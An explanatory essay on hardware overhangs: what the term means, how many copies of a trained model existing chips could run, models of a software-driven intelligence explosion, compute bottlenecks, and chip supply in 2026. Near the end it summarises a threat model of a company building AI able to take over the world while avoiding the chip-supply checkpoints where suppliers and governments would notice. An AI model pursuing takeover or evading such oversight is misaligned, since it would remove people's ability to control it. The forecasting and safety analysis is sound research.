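# Hardware overhang and competition between AI developers as causes of sudden, unpredictable progress

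## What is a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang exists when far more computing power is available than artificial intelligence (AI) systems currently use, so that a new method, a company's decision or the end of a restriction could quickly raise those systems' abilities. Overhangs give forecasters a reason to expect sudden progress even while factories produce chips at a steady rate. People have used the term for at least three different things, and some of the disagreement about overhangs arises because people mean different things by it.

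Suppose researchers at an AI company find a method that trains a model of a given ability with a tenth of the computation the old method took. They can use it in data centres that already exist, and engineers can start running the new code within days. Elon Musk's company xAI built one such data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates its size at roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a chip that Nvidia has sold for AI work since 2022). In spring 2026 xAI agreed to rent the whole site to a competitor, Anthropic.

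A new chip design ten times as fast would have no effect until a factory had made some of the chips. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better software raises the output of every chip already in place, while better hardware raises only the output of chips not yet made.

### Compute and what developers do with it

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

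A model is a huge set of adjustable numbers. A *training run* is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds in text, images or practice problems, and the software adjusts the numbers until the model's output improves. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a public database of such runs, includes both the long first stage and the later fine-tuning in its totals. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer customers or do work inside the company.

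The quantities vary so widely that people compare them in *orders of magnitude*. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of 100. In December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model was 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Colossus 1, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would need about three months to do that much computation. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, which is one order of magnitude about every nineteen months.

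Methods also improve. *Algorithmic progress* means getting the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates it at about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, Monday's tenfold saving would deliver about 22 months of progress at once.

An overhang doesn't require idle chips, which are hard to find in 2026. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), described rental prices for four-year-old H100s rising because customers wanted every available chip. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of proposals to slow AI development, divides a developer's compute between serving customers, advancing the frontier and safety work, and a company can shift busy chips from one of these uses to another. An overhang can consist entirely of *divertible compute*,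 which is hardware that does something else today but could move to training or running the most capable AI at short notice.

### Running overhang

In the oldest of the term's three meanings, a hardware overhang exists if, when developers finish the software for a powerful AI system, there is already enough hardware to run many such systems. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines the term this way in its reference page *Hardware overhang* (2018). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the phrase in this sense in *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing how fast AI might pass from human level to far beyond it, and Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had made the underlying argument in 2010.

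The size of a running overhang is the number of copies of a new AI system that existing hardware could run. It equals the FLOP/s that owners could switch to the system, divided by the FLOP/s that one copy needs. A result close to one means there is no overhang, while a result of a million means that a million copies of the first human-level AI could run at once. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes early and the first powerful systems stay rare because the hardware to run them is still expensive.

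The number is likely to be large because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. The forum writer devrandom gives an example in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 running that model produces about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and devrandom assumed that 40 tokens a second is fast enough for one copy. At that speed, each chip can run 50 copies, and the training cluster can run 1.2 million.

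Devrandom assumed that the same ratio would hold for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The count depends heavily on that assumption. If AGI needed a thousand times more computation per token, there would be only 1,200 copies, about as many as the people in a large office. Present-day counts also depend on the choice of model. When Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, the figure was an upper bound that assumed cheap models. Readers of devrandom's post questioned how much a million copies could accomplish. Identical copies share their blind spots, and one commenter observed that groups of the models then available were not much cleverer than a single one. This is a fair objection to the consequences devrandom drew, but it doesn't affect the count.

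A running overhang can exist by itself. This would happen if a developer had put all 100,000 of its chips into one training run, could not get more, and used a method that nobody would improve on for years. If one copy of the finished model fit on eight chips, the developer could run 12,500 copies the day after training ended.

### Training overhang

Zach Stein-Perlman defined overhang differently in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). In this definition, overhang is the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by enlarging their training runs. Stein-Perlman proposed measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. If *L* is the compute of the largest run so far and *M* is the compute of the largest run that someone could start at short notice, the training overhang is log₁₀(*M*/*L*).

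The word "quickly" excludes chips that a company could order for a building it would still have to build. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, data centres that draw more than a gigawatt usually take years to build, and Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. *M* therefore depends mostly on hardware that is already in place or close to completion. Because the definition also covers permission, a legal limit on training can create an overhang, which is why the term comes up whenever somebody proposes a pause.

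The formula probably overstates how much a developer would gain. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a team would do better on a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had done one of 10²⁷ the year before, but was unsure how much better. A company that scales up its training runs by two orders of magnitude at once may waste some of the compute on mistakes that a smaller run would have exposed. So the ratio of *M* to *L* measures how far the input can jump, but capability may jump by less.

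A company could have a training overhang and no other kind. Suppose it owns enough hardware for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP but has never used more than 10²⁶, because its directors doubt that larger models would be profitable. Its training overhang is two orders of magnitude. Suppose also that its methods are close to the best possible, and that the larger model would reason at such length that running one copy would take the whole data centre. If the directors changed their minds, the company would get a much more capable system without any new ideas, but could run only one copy of it.

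### Insight overhang

The Monday case fits neither definition exactly, because the jump came from an idea and nobody enlarged a training run. A third group of writers has in mind the possibility that one discovery, or a few, would allow powerful AI on far less compute than today's largest runs use. We can call this an "insight overhang" and define its size as log₁₀(*L*/*N*), where *N* is the compute that powerful AI would need with the best method that researchers are close to finding. The insight overhang is hard to measure because nobody knows *N* until someone finds the method.

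*Computing Overhang*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, describes this sense and illustrates it with a benchmark problem in production planning. Computers solved the problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example shows that old methods can waste a lot of computing power. It is weaker evidence of sudden jumps, because the improvement in algorithms averages about one doubling a year over the fifteen years.

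The fullest recent case for a large insight overhang comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might behave. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that a different one will reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Byrnes guessed that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run it. The earlier *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* explains that the brain's signalling comes to at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of a high-end retail card. Such a card running at full speed for a year would perform less than one three-hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra.

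A commenter on the earlier essay disputed the conversion. Only a small share of the brain's connections is active at any moment, and graphics cards handle that kind of scattered work badly, so a count of brain signals may be a poor guide to the card one would need. More fundamentally, although the brain is decent evidence that a method needing little compute exists, it is no evidence that researchers are one insight away from finding it. Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profits at stake, and put AGI at "probably 5–25 years" away.

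If Byrnes is right, though, tens of thousands of actors could build such a system, whereas only a handful of companies can afford today's largest runs. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises a similar worry that cheap, abundant hardware might put superintelligence within reach of small teams. In *backslashN's Shortform* (December 2026), the forum writer backslashN cited a statement by Anthropic that most of the models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN reasoned that if that little compute is enough, international agreements that cover only the biggest clusters may miss dangerous work on smaller ones.

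An example with only an insight overhang is somewhat contrived. In one such case, every developer already trains on all the hardware it can get, in runs that last 100 days. Someone then finds a method that reaches human level in one day on the same machines, but a single copy of the resulting system needs the whole data centre to run. Training takes a hundredth as much compute, but the developer can still run only one copy. In practice, a method that needs little compute for training would very likely need little for running as well. Byrnes expected the chips already in existence to be able to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, which would be a running overhang in addition to the insight overhang.

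### Overhangs that are not about hardware

A *capability overhang* is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. For example, a hospital might pay for a model that can handle its billing but still do the billing by hand. Closing the gap takes staff training, trust and new office routines, but may not require more chips.

The phrase matters here mainly because it appears in the same arguments. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing*, which means deliberately developing the most capable AI more slowly than is possible. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) replied in *Frontier Overhangs* that slower progress would also suit the leading companies commercially, because their models had improved so fast that several overhangs had opened up, including a capability overhang. Thompson argued that slower progress would shrink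 these overhangs, and it might well do so, since users would have time to catch up. But the same slowdown could enlarge a training overhang if chips kept accumulating in the meantime. Someone who mentions "the overhang" in a debate on pacing could mean either the capability overhang or the training overhang.

Newman's essay on the compute crunch uses the word in yet another sense, to mean everything that was already in place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022: factories that made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, vast amounts of digital text, and office work that people already did on computers. The hardware part of this overhang is what factories could switch to making, and chips that haven't been made yet can't be used immediately.

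### Is the term worth keeping?

Some months before *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman had suggested that people stop using the term. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) reports that Stein-Perlman asked friends what it meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this concept was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim is empty unless it specifies the methods. One reader replied with a list of other uses of the term, including how much small, obscure laboratories could achieve and whether controls on compute would change anything.

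For those who wanted a canonical definition, Stein-Perlman also defined hardware overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Commenters objected that this had little to do with Bostrom's question about what happens after AGI arrives. One proposal was to distinguish overhangs before and after AGI. A "pre-AGI" overhang would mean that a discovery could bring AGI before developers had reached the largest runs they could manage. A "post-AGI" overhang would be the gap between the intelligence of the first AGI and that of a better design trained on the same compute.

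The complaint is right about the most common answer, but the canonical definition is useful because outsiders can estimate an overhang defined this way, and a law or a board of directors can change it. It would be a mistake to make this the only meaning, because it leaves out the Monday discovery and the million copies, the cases that most alarm the people who worry about overhangs. It is easy to add a qualifying word before "overhang" to show which meaning is intended.

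In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an older online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant thought that hardware overhangs had probably been used up already and were one-off events in any case. Developers can indeed take the same spare chips into use only once, but new construction can refill an overhang. The claim that overhangs had already been used up now looks wrong. By Newman's figures, the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of it at the end of 2025.

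The worry about all this hardware combines two claims. The first is that slack makes sudden jumps possible, because a discovery or a decision can take effect on machines that already exist. The second is that competition between companies and between states makes the jumps more likely and less careful, because a developer afraid of losing its *lead* (the time or capability by which it is ahead of the next developer) has a reason to use the slack at once and skip time-consuming checks. Either claim could be true without the other. A single developer with enormous reserves of hardware might use them slowly, and rivals with no reserves could race and still have to wait for the next delivery of chips.

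## How does spare computing power turn into a sudden jump?

The claim that spare computing power makes sudden jumps possible goes back to a 2010 conference paper by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg. They asked whether human-level AI would arrive more abruptly if it came early or late. They concluded that it would if it came late, because hardware would keep improving while programmers were stuck.

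### The software-limited argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from an argument that several AI researchers had made, among them Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff:

1. Within several decades, better hardware will make more processing power than the human brain has available at low cost.
2. Once that much power is cheap, someone will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades.
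3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

In the talk summary *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) added a further step: human-level AI would lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems at a growing pace. Sandberg found the hardware premise "pretty plausible" and the explosion moderately plausible, since owners can copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics usually attack premise 2. By Sandberg's figures, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much. Perhaps progress was limited by a lack of ideas, which come in sequence because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could achieve more than 1,000 people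 working for ten.

How fast AI can progress after reaching human level depends on whether hardware or software was the last requirement to be met. If hardware comes last, researchers already know how to build a human-level AI and are waiting for a big enough computer. They will build the AI as soon as they can afford to, on a machine that takes their whole budget, and will have no money left for a second copy. Progress after that can go no faster than the growth of hardware. If software comes last, hardware passes the level needed for a human-level AI and keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing idea. When somebody finds it, the available machines can run many copies of the new AI, or a faster or larger version.

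In a hypothetical example, the amount of hardware a project can afford doubles every two years, and this year it is just enough to run one human-level AI. If the software is ready now, the project runs one copy this year and two copies two years from now. If the software takes another twenty years, the project runs 1,024 copies on the first day.

Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect AI to arrive early and gradually, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and suddenly, since a late but gradual arrival seemed hard to argue for. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses the same reasoning to argue that AGI would arrive more gradually if it came soon, because the compute overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later.

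I would put less weight on this distinction today than in 2010, for two reasons that have opposite effects on how much spare hardware would be available after a breakthrough. Shulman and Sandberg treated hardware growth as independent of what AI researchers do. The growth in AI chips now depends on orders from AI companies and their customers, and if software stalled for a decade, many of those orders would stop. There would then be less spare hardware at the time of a late breakthrough than the argument predicts. On the other hand, the hardware-limited case no longer ends with a single copy, because developers now train their systems, and a cluster big enough for the training can run a great many copies afterwards.

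### Copies of the finished model

A hypothetical training run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need a cluster that performs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the chips work at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that is about 290,000 H100s, roughly the size of Colossus 1.

A model performs about two operations per token for each of its active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses for that token. A model with 10¹² active parameters that produces 100 tokens a second therefore needs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (FLOP/s). Hardware that performs about 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s could run about 580,000 copies at that speed.

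The real number would be lower. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and if they managed only 10 per cent of peak speed, the cluster would run about 145,000 copies. That is still a lot of copies, and making the model bigger doesn't change the answer much. As a rule of thumb, learning from existing text takes six operations per parameter for each token and producing text takes two, so

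copies ≈ 3*D* / (*T* × *s*),

where *D* is the number of tokens in the training run, *T* is its length in seconds and *s* is the number of tokens a copy produces each second. The number of parameters cancels out: a larger model costs more to run, but its developer also needed a larger cluster to train it. The overhang exists because the model learns from far more text than one copy could write in the same 100 days. In the example, *D* is about 170 trillion tokens and one copy would write less than a billion.

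Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a company with enough compute to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Like devrandom's count, this one would shrink if the first AI able to do all the work of an AI researcher needed a lot of compute to run. It might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, though Forethought expected better methods to reduce the compute needed soon afterwards.

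A deeper objection is that nothing so abrupt would happen, because weaker systems would have come first. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one, and that this worse version would already transform the economy. If so, when the first human-level system finishes training, the world's chips will already be running huge numbers of copies of its predecessor. Their owners would replace those with about as many copies of the new system, each a little better than the one it replaced.

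Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of sudden takeoff, doubted that the last step would be small. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the dispute, explains the argument from evolution that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet humans can do vastly more with theirs. There may be a "secret sauce" of intelligence that makes further progress quick for whoever finds it. Christiano gave this some weight but thought it left out optimisation for performance. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to build rockets, whereas AI companies look hard for every gain that customers would pay for and are less likely to miss a huge one.

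The history of language models fits Christiano's picture better so far, since every strong model has had a somewhat weaker predecessor in wide use. One participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a forum discussion of a proposed treaty on AI, said that there have been few sudden improvements in design that work with far less compute than the leading models use.

But continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The forecaster Tom Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Christiano's argument also depends on somebody being free to build the slightly worse version. If a law or a company's directors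 have kept hardware out of large training runs, weaker systems can't have used up that spare computing power.

### A larger training run

Running more copies of a model doesn't make any of them cleverer. To get a cleverer model, a company can use its spare hardware for a bigger training run. Forethought's example is GPT-3, which OpenAI built as more or less a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2's output was mostly babble, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code.

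In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by former OpenAI staff and others, a company trains one model with 10²⁷ FLOP and prepares to train another with 10²⁸, 500 times GPT-4's total. It has to finish new data centres before the second run, whereas in a training overhang the data centres already exist. Suppose a developer owns ten clusters like the one in the copies example, and uses one for training and nine to serve customers. If it moves all ten to training, and its engineers can make them work as one machine, it can do 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. If its researchers have also just found a method that needs a tenth of the compute, the result would match a 10²⁹ FLOP run using the old method.

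Multiplying the recent growth rates of compute and methods gives a combined improvement of about fifteenfold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gain takes about 20 months. This developer gets it in a little over three months, but has almost no customers until the run ends.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people expect too much from hardware. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in compute produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

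Some of these linear gains look small because of the scale used to measure them. In chess, an extra 400 rating points means ten-to-one odds of beating the old player, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A jump also doesn't require large returns to compute. If each tenfold increase produces one modest step in ability, the developer above takes two steps in 100 days, when its rivals and regulators expected them to take 20 months. Thorstad's evidence counts against the idea that hardware alone could take AI far beyond human intelligence.

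### AI systems that do AI research

Spare chips can also run AI systems that look for better methods. This has begun on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, made discoveries that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). If AI did most of a company's research, the company could speed up that research by giving the AI more chips.

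A simple way to describe the effect is to write research speed as proportional to compute to the power *a*:

speed ∝ *C*ᵃ.

Doubling the compute would double the speed if *a* were 1 and make no difference if *a* were 0. Given an estimate of the speed-up from extra compute, *a* is the logarithm of the speed-up divided by the logarithm of the factor by which compute increased.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. This implies an *a* of about 0.7. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also published by Forethought, Parrack (2026) suggested that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable, which implies an *a*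 of about 0.5. In a discussion under a post by the AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen, Ryan Greenblatt guessed, partly from informal polls, that AI researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which implies an *a* of about 0.4.

| Estimate | *a* | Speed with 10 times the compute | Speed with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, cited by Forethought | 0.7 | 5 times | 25 times |
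| Parrack | 0.5 | about 3 times | about 10 times |
| Greenblatt, in the discussion of Greenblatt and Mallen | 0.4 | 2.5 times | about 6 times |

The gap between 10 times and 25 times matters most where compute has piled up for years, as it might under a treaty that later collapsed. All three estimates put *a* below 1, mainly because research doesn't divide neatly among more workers. Two teams may find the same thing, and some tasks can't start until others finish.

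Greenblatt's figure is low partly because it concerns human researchers, whose number doesn't grow when their employer buys chips, whereas more chips can run more AI researchers. Greenblatt modelled research speed as compute^0.4 × labour^0.6, and assumed that ten times as many workers in parallel provide only about five times (10^0.7) as much labour. If the workers also run on chips, ten times the compute would give about 6.6 times the speed, an *a* of roughly 0.8. So the same spare hardware would increase research speed more once AI had taken over the work than it does now. But these are guesses from a handful of people, and nobody has observed a laboratory in which AI does all the research.

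### When would progress speed up by itself?

Adding chips speeds up research once. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, AI systems' research has to make them better at research. In this process, called a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, AI systems find better methods, use them to do more research on the same chips, and so find still better methods.

Forethought's 2025 report explains the condition with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers, methods have improved enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. Ideas then get harder to find. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. Suppose instead that the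 second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would stop the process well before infinity.

The general measure is *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. With chips fixed and AI doing all the work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Even slowing progress could be alarming. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months before progress became sluggish. With an *r* of 3, the same improvement would take about ten weeks.

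Past research gives rough estimates of *r*. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for solvers for one class of logic problems. After allowing for the fixed supply of chips, Forethought estimated that *r* is between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes.

A newer model splits software progress into two parts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that older models let enough weak researchers stand in for one strong one, as if some number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. An explosion requires both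 of these returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = *λη*/*β*

capability returns = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*)

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* falls below 1 when parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. Better technology raises efficiency at a rate *η* and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do at a rate *μ*. *σ* measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With efficiency gains alone, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to humans still hold up the overall work. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and do less on each.

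Tadepalli used recent data to estimate capability returns at 3.45 and efficiency returns at 1.07, the latter barely above the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations, ranging from none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress to 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so measuring it properly could change the 49 per cent figure considerably.

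The number of chips appears in neither condition, so in this model a hardware overhang makes an explosion start faster but doesn't affect whether one happens. However, the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and much of the disagreement is about those chips.

### Would the researchers run out of experiments?

Even a brilliant AI researcher has to test ideas, and tests take compute. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might be stuck waiting to run their tests.

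Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Epoch AI pointed out that it is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that if AI research were similar, progress could reach at most about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a company had. The usual economic estimates give ceilings from 2 to 100 times the present speed.

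Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on wages, staff numbers and the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per researcher. The first version of their model gives an elasticity of 2.58 from this pattern, which means thinking can easily replace compute. The second version counts only experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

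The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and because Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in the second version.

Forethought's note has several replies to the bottleneck objection. Better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Cleverer researchers choose better experiments and stop bad ones early, and the manufacturing figures don't cover workers who keep getting cleverer. These researchers may also be able to learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. I think the best reply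 is historical. For ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments of that size. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, but a milder bottleneck is still possible. The note predicted that compute would start to limit progress after a few orders of magnitude, and gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Greenblatt put the chance of a software-driven explosion at about 50 per cent, but set the threshold at only a 500-fold gain above the trend. Neither figure estimates the same thing as Tadepalli's 49 per cent, which does not account for experiments.

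A hardware overhang matters more if compute is a bottleneck for research. In the formula behind these ceilings, the maximum speed is proportional to the compute available for research. A company limited to six times today's speed could in principle reach sixty times if it diverted enough chips to give its experiments ten times as much compute. It would gain less if useful experiments had to grow along with its largest models.

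### Are ideas too hard to find?

Thorstad also argues, more generally, that good ideas run out. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chip companies kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, only by doing vastly more research, because by the end each unit of research achieved an eighteenth of what it had at the start. AI researchers would draw on the same supply of ideas as human ones, so they would face the same difficulty once the easy ideas were used up.

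Thorstad also objected to Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modeled an AI's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. The model produces explosive growth because Bostrom assumed that the difficulty falls as the AI becomes more intelligent. He based this assumption on the steady doubling of computing capacity, treating the effort behind that doubling as roughly constant. Thorstad is right that the effort was not roughly constant.

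Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. The models above already include this effect, and progress accelerates in them if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In Thorstad's own example, chip capacity doubled every two years, which makes about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes *r* about 5 for chips, well above the threshold of 1, even though ideas were getting harder to find the whole time. It may not be 5 for AI software, and nobody knows how long any value above 1 would last. Forethought accepted that *r* must fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits.

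Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and the burden of proof does seem to me to lie with those who make that claim. The sudden jump that a hardware overhang might cause is much smaller. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

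### Steps that nobody can hurry

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers and chips there are. If nine tenths of a project becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be shortened, the project goes only ten times as fast. Thorstad gives this arithmetic for algorithms, but it applies to research projects too.

Shulman and Sandberg explained the late arrival of AI by supposing that insights come slowly however many people look for them. This creates a problem for their argument, because a sudden crowd of AI researchers shouldn't find insights quickly either. The argument can still work if AI researchers are faster as well as more numerous. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* sketches a case that begins with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed and ends with 30 million much cleverer ones thinking at 120 times human speed,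 though it presents the specific numbers with little confidence. Faster thinking would shorten the gaps between experiments, but the experiments would take as long as before.

Training causes the longest delay. If each generation of AI has to train its successor from scratch in a 100-day run, a year allows between three and four generations. Forethought's 2025 report argues that the runs could get shorter. If methods become 30 times more efficient, a developer can cut training time to a third and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. AI researchers could also improve a model without retraining it, by giving it better tools and instructions or a short round of fine-tuning.

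Spare hardware can also shorten training. Ten times as many chips could in principle finish a 100-day run in ten days, although exchanging results between them would take up some of the time saved. But a developer can't use the same chips or efficiency gains both to shorten training and to improve the model. I expect training time to stretch an intelligence explosion from weeks to months or longer, but it wouldn't prevent a single jump, which needs only one good run.

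A developer could therefore make a lot of progress without a software-driven explosion. Greenblatt and Mallen asked whether a company could build AI powerful enough to have a real chance of taking over the world without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold beyond the existing trend. Besides a software-driven explosion, they listed a hardware overhang, a large algorithmic advance and a one-off acceleration from automated research as ways this could happen. Assuming AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, they estimated about a 75 per cent chance that this is feasible and about a 60 per cent chance that it would happen.

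They cared about chip production because it is slow and public. New factories take years to build, and a company that needed them would have to deal with suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes machines that print advanced chips. ASML and the Dutch government would learn how powerful the AI was while they could still set conditions. A company that already had enough chips wouldn't need to tell them.

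## How much computing power could be diverted in 2026?

In 2026, a leading AI developer could probably assemble enough computing power for a training run about ten times the size of the largest so far without buying more chips, if it stopped nearly all its researchers' other work. This is true even though computing power is so scarce that developers ration customers' access, pay rising rents for old hardware and lease data centres from rivals.

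### The supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its newest chip, Rubin, by the end of July.

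By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, but buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI calculated that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The total stock has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would pass 50 million by the end of 2026.

The capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This capacity grew faster than raw computing power largely because newer chips are better at running agents. So a running overhang can grow faster than a training overhang even though both depend on the same chips.

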